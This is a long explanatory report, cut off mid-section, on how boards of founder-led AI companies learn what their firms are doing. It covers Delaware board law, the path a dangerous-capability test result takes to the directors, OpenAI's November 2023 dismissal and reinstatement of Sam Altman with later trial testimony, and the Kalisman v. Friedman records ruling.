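# Board information rights and oversight of founder-led AI companies

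## How a board learns what its company is doing

A board of directors is legally responsible for directing a company and for hiring and removing its chief executive. Most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they supervise. This gap between authority and knowledge is an old problem in corporate governance, the law and custom that determine who decides what inside a company. It now matters for AI policy too, because founders lead several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI. On paper, these companies' directors can slow or stop a dangerous product. How effective that power is depends on what a board can learn and from whom, what it can do in response, and who can stop it.

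### Who decides what

Many large American companies, including several AI developers, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Officers are senior executives, such as the chief executive and the general counsel (the company's top lawyer), who run the business day to day under the board's authority. Shareholders, called stockholders in Delaware, do not manage the company, but they elect the directors, vote on some major transactions, and can usually remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes the arrangement as one of trust, in which directors decide what happens to money that stockholders have at risk.

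Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and to put the company's interests before their own. Delaware courts generally defer to the business decisions of directors who meet both duties, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's summary of its law. To receive this deference, directors must first have informed themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them" (Sharpe, 2013, *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*). But Delaware's corporate statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on what the company's officers report. A director who reads the chief executive's papers and honestly believes them therefore faces little legal risk and has little legal reason to look for other information until something seems wrong.

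An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company's managers or controlling owner. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Nili 2021) found that boards designate their own members as independent and give investors little information about why. Once a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock-exchange rules, Delaware courts presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party, and only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn the presumption.

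A controlling stockholder is a person or group with enough votes or influence to decide who sits on the board or what the company does. Under the Delaware Code's rules on conflicted deals, a person or group qualifies by holding a majority of the votes, having the right to choose most of the board, or holding at least a third of the votes along with enough managerial authority to have the same power in practice. Founders often keep control through supervoting stock, which carries more votes per share than the company's other stock.

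A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. PBC status does not determine who appoints those directors. OpenAI is a PBC controlled by a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition that tracks OpenAI's restructuring agreements, the parent has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them.

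### Why directors depend on the chief executive

The plainest reason a board may not know what its company is doing is lack of time. In *Board Overload*, Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) found that the typical board of a large American company has about ten members and meets about eight times a year. Those figures have barely changed in two decades, while the list of subjects has grown to include cybersecurity, climate and AI. One industry study they cite found that the "board pack", the reading directors receive before a meeting, runs to around 600 pages and that a director spends three to four hours on it, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. In a survey by the same firm, 57% of directors had trouble recognising the key messages in their papers, and 42% thought managers were not up-front enough about bad news. The survey measures directors' impressions, so it cannot show how much bad news failed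 to reach them, but their answers carry some weight because directors have little to gain from admitting that they are badly informed.

The chief executive also shapes a decision before the board sees it. Sharpe divides corporate decisions into five steps: identifying a problem, analysing it, choosing a response, approving it and carrying it out. Managers usually do the first three, so directors first get involved at approval, using facts that the chief executive's team has gathered and screened. At many companies the chief executive also chairs the board. Some of these companies appoint a lead director, an independent member who runs the sessions held without executives. But in a survey that Sharpe cites, now more than a decade old, only eight of 29 companies with a lead director let that person approve the agenda, and only six let them approve the information sent to the board.

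Even an honest chief executive can give the board a skewed picture, because someone committed to a plan tends to overvalue the evidence for it and will choose what goes in the board papers accordingly. Sharpe argues that a more independent board may rely more on the chief executive, since outside directors know less about the company than insiders do. Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. Howard Schultz, who stepped down as chief executive of Starbucks in 2000 and stayed on as chairman, later admitted that he had failed to notice the company's strategic mistakes. Sharpe also cites studies that find little or no link between having a separate chairman and company performance, though performance is a crude measure of what a board knew.

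### Six routes into the boardroom

Directors learn about the company from management's reports, direct contact with executives and staff, auditors and lawyers, employee complaints, outside reviewers, and the press. Of these sources, the chief executive has the most control over management's reports. Management chooses their content, order and emphasis, and many managers do not give the board the performance measures they use themselves.

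Direct contact with staff is harder for the chief executive to filter, but he or she can still decide who presents, sit in on the conversation, and influence the career of whoever speaks. Sharpe recommends giving directors open access to staff but concedes that this could undermine the chief executive. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which directors who asked tough questions were no longer invited to informal meetings.

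Auditors and outside lawyers have their own professional duties, and at a listed company a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. But Sharpe warns that many of these gatekeepers are screened and selected by chief executives or heavily influenced by management's views. A financial auditor checks the accounts and is not responsible for finding out whether an AI model can break into a power company's network.

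What a board learns from employee complaints depends on who receives them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose among recipients. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a director. The board hears about other complaints in quarterly updates, or promptly if the company substantiates a complaint and finds a material safety risk. The company therefore investigates most complaints before directors hear the details.

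The independence of outside reviewers depends on how they are chosen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the choice to the company, which "may" seek input from external experts. Anthropic shares the choice with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake that elects most of the company's directors. Since April 2026, the Trust has had the power to approve the reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports and to request a review, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

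Directors can learn about their company from the press without the chief executive's cooperation, but press reports are often late and sometimes disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's reply that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders concerned all reported to its head of safety. A director who read both accounts would have had to ask someone inside the company which was right. Directors also have a legal right to see company records, but it is most useful to those who already have some idea what to ask for.

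### Votes, office and loyalty

A founder can hold power over a board in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. The most secure is a majority of the votes, which lets the founder replace the directors, so even a well-informed board may be unable to act.

A chief executive has control over information, staff and the timing of decisions. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but that control affects whether directors ever learn of a reason to do so.

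Loyalty is harder to see in a company's legal documents. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) describes chief executives whose power comes from a widespread belief that nobody else could produce the same returns. Reed Hastings held under 2% of Netflix and Steve Jobs under 1% of Apple, so neither had enough shares to control the vote. Independent directors do not solve this problem, because they may share the belief. Even without a conflict of interest, a director who thinks that losing the founder would wreck the company will hesitate to question a strategy or punish misconduct. Employees can share the belief too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

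Hamdani and Kastiel argue that the power a founder draws from investors' faith limits itself, because it fades when they lose that faith, as Jobs found when Apple pushed him out in the 1980s. Their own account of supervoting stock weakens this argument. Founders whom investors consider irreplaceable can bargain for extra votes when the company first sells shares to the public, and they can keep those votes after investors lose faith in them. Delaware law has also become less willing to treat loyalty to a founder as control. A Delaware court once treated Musk as Tesla's controller when he held about 22% of the shares, partly because of his singular importance to the company. Under the state's current definition, a holder with 22% of the votes would not count as a controller unless he also had a right to choose most of the board.

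### What is different about an AI developer

The facts an AI developer's board most needs are technical and can change between meetings. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), about a forthcoming model called Astra. Tests over the previous few days had led OpenAI to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Boards of large American companies meet about every seven weeks on average. A board on that schedule would have had to rely on someone deciding to call or email its members between meetings.

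Interpreting the results also requires judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its danger thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. A director cannot check such an assessment the way an audit committee checks a cash balance.

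The people at risk may have no connection to the company. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals, the victims would be patients, who have no vote on the company's directors. Shareholders offer these outsiders only weak protection. Hamdani and Kastiel expect shareholders to tolerate conduct by a star chief executive that harms third parties, as long as it does not significantly reduce the company's value.

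### One test result, from the engineer to the board

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tests whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack. The published procedures of OpenAI and Anthropic show roughly who would receive the result next.

Information about a model's capabilities can be lost during testing, and nobody who receives the results, including the board, can recover it from them. A model that gets poor instructions or weak tools will look less capable than it is, which is why OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

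The engineer's score then goes into a report. At OpenAI, staff compile the automated test results and any noteworthy observations into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. "Below the threshold" may describe a model that scored far below it or one that nearly reached it, and an engineer's doubts about the test may appear only in a footnote. The group weighs all the evidence and may call for deeper study. If the score fell below the preset threshold, the group may also recommend no further action, so a model that nearly reached it could receive no further review.

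OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans. Because these executives have a product to release, they may interpret an ambiguous result favorably without hiding anything.

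Anthropic's directors and trustees normally receive the risk report after this approval, together with the decision and the internal feedback on the report. Sending the feedback is a safeguard because it can show the board objections to the decision. The timing is less helpful, because the board is reviewing a decision that management has already made. The directors and trustees must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

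Last, directors have to notice and understand the test result at the meeting. It may be one paragraph in a board pack of several hundred pages, and the person explaining it may be the executive who approved the release. The engineer who ran the test is probably not there.

An employee who runs a test may well find out if her result has changed on its way to the board. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, and Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff. It is less clear what she can do next. Both companies let employees report violations of their safety policies, but a weak test or an optimistic summary may not violate those policies.

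## OpenAI in November 2023: directors who did not trust their chief executive's account

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. They had full legal power to do it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and because a nonprofit has no shareholders, nobody could vote the directors out. Within days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

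Much of the sworn evidence about that week comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. He accused Altman of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and his lawyers used the dismissal to attack Altman's honesty. Several people involved in the dismissal testified, some in depositions (sworn interviews recorded before trial), and both sides questioned them. But they were speaking more than a year after the events, and the lawyers chose topics to help them win the dispute over OpenAI's mission.

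Three of the four directors were independent: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the other two board seats.

McCauley had joined the board in 2018, attracted by a structure that she thought could resist pressure from investors. She testified that this structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023 the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (trial report, The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman rejected this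 testimony on the witness stand. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

### What the directors say they were not told

Five complaints about information recur in the testimony and the press accounts, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

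The best-known episode concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Toner told an interviewer in 2024 that the board learned of the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in a deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. She had found out from screenshots and was not surprised, because she was used to the board hearing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Her complaint must be about the outside directors, since the executives on the board presumably knew what their own company was releasing. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, answered for OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024. They said that ChatGPT had begun as a research project and ran on a model that had already been available for more than eight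 months. They disputed the importance of the launch but did not deny that the directors had not been told in advance. Few people at the time expected ChatGPT to become as important as it did, so the episode is weak evidence of concealment and better evidence of how little the outside directors normally heard.

The second complaint is about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal that Altman owned the fund personally and did not tell the board. At trial Altman agreed that he had been the fund's general partner, the party that controls a fund. In the live coverage by Lopatto (2026), he called the arrangement temporary and said he had never received any money from it. He said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the role to anyone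 else would have had adverse tax effects. The ownership is therefore agreed, and only the disclosure is in dispute. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman, answering broader questions about his investments, also testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. His explanation of the fund could be true without answering the complaint, because a board has to know what its chief executive owns in order to judge which decisions he should stay out of, whether or not he makes money from it.

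The other three complaints involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that this body had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. This complaint differs from the others because a director checked a specific statement and found it wrong. Her finding does not establish whether Altman knew the statement was wrong when he made it. The story also reached the public through a newspaper, and Altman's denial at trial was general.

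The fourth complaint concerns a test of GPT-4 in India. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model there through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Campbell's testimony supports the claim about timing, but the claim that matters more for the board, that Altman did not tell the directors about the breach, comes from Hagey's reporting. Accounts also differ on his part in the release. Altman allowed it, according to thezvi's summary, while Campbell described something that Microsoft did. If Microsoft acted alone, the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors afterwards.

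The last complaint has the most direct testimony behind it, but it alleges a false statement to an officer, not to the board. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the safety board did not need to review it. Murati then asked Jason Kwon, who headed that department. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports her testimony that the two men's accounts did not match. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. She also called the matter a "misalignment" between the two men, a milder word that leaves room for a misunderstanding.

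David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. He said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on that assumption, and Sutskever, who had reported the story to the board, conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

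In October 2023 the directors came to distrust what Altman told them about one another. Toner had co-written a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said. Toner has said that Altman was lying to other directors to push her out when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. But Sutskever testified that he thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, discussed Toner's departure with Altman, and at one point supported it.

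### A memo built on one officer's screenshots

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. The board once had nine members. Three of Altman's allies left and were not replaced, thezvi writes, which gave the four directors who later removed him a majority.

Toner said the dismissal began with a conversation in which Sutskever told her his concerns. He also talked to the other independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought dismissal was the right response. He also wrote a second memo, critical of Brockman.

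Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." The fear was plausible, but the precaution meant that the directors read the accusations without Altman's answers.

Nearly all the evidence came from Murati. Sutskever testified that she gave him most or perhaps all of the screenshots. Screenshots are better evidence than memory because they preserve what people wrote at the time, but someone still chooses which ones to pass on. The memo also claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He did not check it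 with Lightcap, ask Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo story, or speak to Diane Yoon, who according to the memo had been present at meetings between Altman and Murati. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

The memo suggested that its readers talk to certain employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether any director had done so, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors.

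These admissions are specific and reflect badly on Sutskever, which makes them easier to believe. But OpenAI's lawyer drew them out, and she had good reason to make the memo look flimsy. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He added that secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but as an invitation to investigate further. He called the process that led to the dismissal rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

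The memo reflected more than one executive's grievances. Murati had already made some of the same complaints directly to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which she criticised the "constant panic" around projects and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She stood by these criticisms at trial, testifying that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The directors could also compare the memo with their own experience. Toner testified that what Sutskever and Murati told them materially advanced concerns that the board already had. She had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and discovered the missing safety approvals before she read the memo.

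### From dismissal to reinstatement

OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman lost his seat on the board.

The directors held back the details partly to protect Murati, according to thezvi's reading of Hagey's account. If they had published their examples, staff could have guessed where most of them came from. In that account, they did not explain their reasons to Murati when they asked her to take over. They had done so by the early hours of Monday, when she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". Altman has called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). McCauley testified that she and other directors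 heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Employees had only a single sentence from the board to weigh against that version.

Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The executives did, and they warned the directors in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that it would be consistent, which probably did not help with people whose jobs were at stake. Her position is defensible for a charity whose purpose is to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, since closing the company could serve that purpose in some circumstances. Sutskever accepted that this could be true in extreme cases, but did not think this was one of them.

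Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy with the idea, and the other directors were more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday the board stated that it "firmly stands by its decision" and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Murati refused to sign the statement. By then she was working to bring Altman back, and they exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Despite its public statement, the board was negotiating in private. Altman wrote to Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" and that D'Angelo was trying to get the others to agree on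 a new arrangement, which Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had rejected.

More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, with Murati as the first signatory. They objected to how the board had removed Altman and Brockman, and to its replacement of Murati within two days. Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Murati had asked the board to legitimise its decision, but in Toner's view she did not see that her own support could have done so. Murati's place as first signatory supports Toner's account, although Toner was testifying about a former ally who had changed sides.

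Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign believable. Nadella offered to hire all of them into a new unit under Altman, so resigning carried little risk. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main outside investor and supplied its computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025).

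Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, which they had few chances to sell. After the dismissal, according to the same chapter, outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering marking the company's equity down to zero. When a sale did go through in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, almost three times the $29 billion valuation at the previous sale a year earlier. This does not prove that money motivated the employees who signed the letter. Some surely admired Altman, and others may have been angry that nobody would tell them why he had been dismissed.

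Sutskever also signed the letter. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, and that he had not been worried about his own equity. The board kept its legal power despite his change of mind, because Altman and Brockman were gone and three of the four remaining directors had not signed. They could have kept Shear and let the staff leave, but they could no longer dismiss Altman and still have a functioning company. Later that week the directors agreed to reinstate him, and all but D'Angelo agreed to give up their seats.

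### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, both members of the new board, led a special committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024.

In its published findings, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The new board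 declared its full confidence in Altman and reappointed him as a director. It also announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

OpenAI published a summary of these findings but no written report, and did not say in the announcement whether WilmerHale had written one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the firm concluded about the Startup Fund or the safety approvals, or whether it reached a view on any particular statement. The finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal could hold whether he misled the board several times or never. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too removed from the investigation to judge it.

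Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that their experience at OpenAI had convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

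The first point is narrower than it sounds, because Toner had never based her case on a dangerous product. She complained that the directors could not believe what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and "loss of trust" describes that complaint fairly well. The second point is based on what two people observed while working closely with Altman, but they could not easily have known what he left out. The old board had also accepted what Toner called his "innocuous-sounding" explanations for years.

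Former employees might also have had something to say, but under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, they risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. When this became public in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it but should have.

### What the Musk verdict decided

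The trial could have reopened the question of Altman's position, because Musk was asking the court to remove him from OpenAI's board. It ended on 18 May 2026 after about three weeks of testimony. The nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were "dismissed as untimely", and that the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed as a result.

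The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). They made no finding on whether Altman had been candid with his board. They would not have had to make one even if Musk had sued in time, because his claims depended on whether the founders had created and broken a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. The testimony about November 2023 was relevant mainly to Altman's credibility. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman on the question of his candor nor confirms what Toner, McCauley and Murati said under oath.

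Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had already suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. As of early December 2026, there was no reliable report that he had filed the appeal or that the court had ruled.

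### A powerless board or a clumsy one

Scholars have drawn different lessons from the board's defeat. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their social purpose. If a bidder offers to buy a responsibly run public company and raise its profits by polluting, each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean but takes the money anyway, because a single vote hardly affects the outcome. Directors who expect this adopt the more profitable policy themselves to keep the bidder away. The usual remedy is to protect the board from its shareholders.

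OpenAI had done this about as thoroughly as anyone could, but the chapter argues that it was guarding against the wrong people. The company had given large claims on future profits to its staff and to Microsoft, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Ordinary shareholders can sell their stock or sue, but scarce researchers and the supplier of a company's computers can shut it down by leaving. Salaried employees also have reason to prefer a stable employer, whereas those who own part of the profits will accept more risk for a bigger reward. On this account, the directors may have misjudged who held power because they were so far from the daily business, and they had little choice once the staff and Microsoft combined against them. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI.

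The theory explains the employees' leverage better than their motives. By their own account, the directors dismissed Altman because they could not trust him, and they had not ordered the company to earn less or release its products more slowly. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". An investor can want a more honest chief executive for purely financial reasons. Removing Altman threatened the value of the shares only if people believed the company would collapse without him, the kind of belief Hamdani and Kastiel describe in their work on superstar chief executives. Once 750 people had threatened to leave, it hardly mattered whether that belief had been true when the directors dismissed him.

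The chapter considers paying staff in ways that would weaken their interest in profit at any cost. For instance, a company could make the number of shares an employee receives after three years depend on whether it has met its safety goals. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. According to the chapter, an outside body would be more trustworthy for this than a board that might itself drift. Three years is also short compared with the time some AI risks may take to appear.

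By contrast, two Harvard scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for raising money from profit-seeking investors and then letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. In their 2026 paper, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they say they know of only one earlier case, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, and judge that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A reader who agrees might see the revolt of November 2023 as a useful check on four directors who answered to nobody.

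A simpler rival explanation is that the board had a workable power and used it badly. Thezvi broadly takes this view, arguing that Altman's conduct justified dismissal, that the directors botched the execution, and that OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else had events gone differently. Sutskever's remarks about a rushed process and an inexperienced board support this explanation, as do WilmerHale's findings on the missing inquiry. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision, although much of their evidence had come from her. They had no explanation ready for the staff or Microsoft.

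Altman's dismissal probably would not have been reversed without both the board's mistakes and the employees' leverage. Boards often dismiss chief executives clumsily and survive, because employees cannot normally move together, within days, to an investor that already runs their computers. OpenAI's employees had that option from Monday on. A fuller explanation on the Friday might have persuaded many of them not to use it, since their letter was largely a complaint about process. No one can know whether better preparation would have been enough, because Microsoft would still have wanted Altman and the shares would still have been at risk.

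The directors could at least have checked the memo before voting by hiring their own lawyers, interviewing the employees whom Sutskever named, and putting the main accusations to Altman. Delaware law also gives directors a right to see company records, which the court upheld in Kalisman v. Friedman, and it can hold executives liable for keeping important facts from a board, as in the Mindbody and Haley cases. Each of these checks would have taken time, and most would have revealed the inquiry to Altman. Sutskever feared this, and the directors chose to act quickly and secretly. They then had to defend their vote with evidence they had not tested and could not show to anyone.

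## Kalisman v. Friedman: a director's right to see company records

A director of a Delaware company who doubts the chief executive's account can demand the company's records. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes inside companies, to order the company to produce them. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, Laster (2013), a judge on that court, upheld this right for a director whose colleagues had planned a major deal without telling him.

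### The dispute at Morgans Hotel Group

Jason Kalisman joined the board of Morgans Hotel Group, a listed hotel company, in April 2011. He was a founding member of OTK Associates, Morgans' largest shareholder, with about 13.9% of the common stock. From December 2011 he sat on a four-member special committee that studied the company's strategic options. By his account, that work stalled in November 2012. It resumed soon after 18 March 2013, when OTK announced that it would nominate seven candidates for the board's eight seats at the next annual meeting.

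Kalisman's fellow directors kept the new work from him. When he asked, the company's lawyer told him that no transaction was under consideration. On Friday 29 March, an email gave notice of a board meeting the next day to approve one. Morgans would transfer the Delano Hotel in Miami Beach and a subsidiary to investment firms controlled by Ronald Burkle, another director, in exchange for Morgans securities, including $88 million of the company's debt. The firms would also buy any shares left over from a $100 million offering to existing shareholders. Kalisman alleged that the board expected this to leave the firms with about 32% of the common stock, more than twice OTK's stake.

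Kalisman received about 460 pages of papers that Friday, including a 54-page valuation that arrived in the evening. On Saturday afternoon he objected to the short notice. The other committee members formed a subcommittee without him, and a few hours later every director except Kalisman voted for the deal.

Kalisman sued on Monday. Among other things, he wanted the advice that lawyers for the company and the committee had given while the other directors planned the deal. They refused, citing attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. On 15 April, Kalisman asked the court to settle the question, and Laster ruled two days later.

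### Equal access, including legal advice

Laster began with earlier decisions that called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered in nature". A company must give each director whatever information it gives the others. Directors need this information because Delaware law makes each of them responsible for the company.

The same reasoning applies to legal advice. When a lawyer advises a board, all its directors are joint clients, and one joint client cannot assert privilege against another. The defendants cited decisions from other jurisdictions that let a board majority withhold advice from a director, but Laster replied that those decisions did not reflect Delaware law.

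The defendants also argued that Kalisman would use the material to harm the company. Laster answered that fear of misuse is not a reason to refuse, because the company can sue a director who breaches his duties. Concrete evidence might have changed the result, and Laster pointed to a 2006 case in which a director sought records on behalf of a shareholder that wanted to sell its shares. That director stood to earn a percentage of the sale price.

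Laster ordered the law firms to produce their documents, including their lawyers' internal discussions. He accepted Kalisman's proposal for a "Kalisman-only" category, which kept privileged papers from OTK. The company could withhold only legal advice and lawyers' work on the disputed matters dating from after the 30 March board meeting. Although this was a strong ruling for a director, Kalisman got the papers as evidence for a lawsuit, too late to use them in the board's deliberations before the vote.

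### When a board can withhold legal advice

Laster recognised three limits on a director's access to privileged material. One is that directors can agree in advance to receive less of it. Delaware law restricts directors' freedom to contract out of their duties, so it is unsettled how far such an agreement can go. Nobody claimed that Morgans had one.

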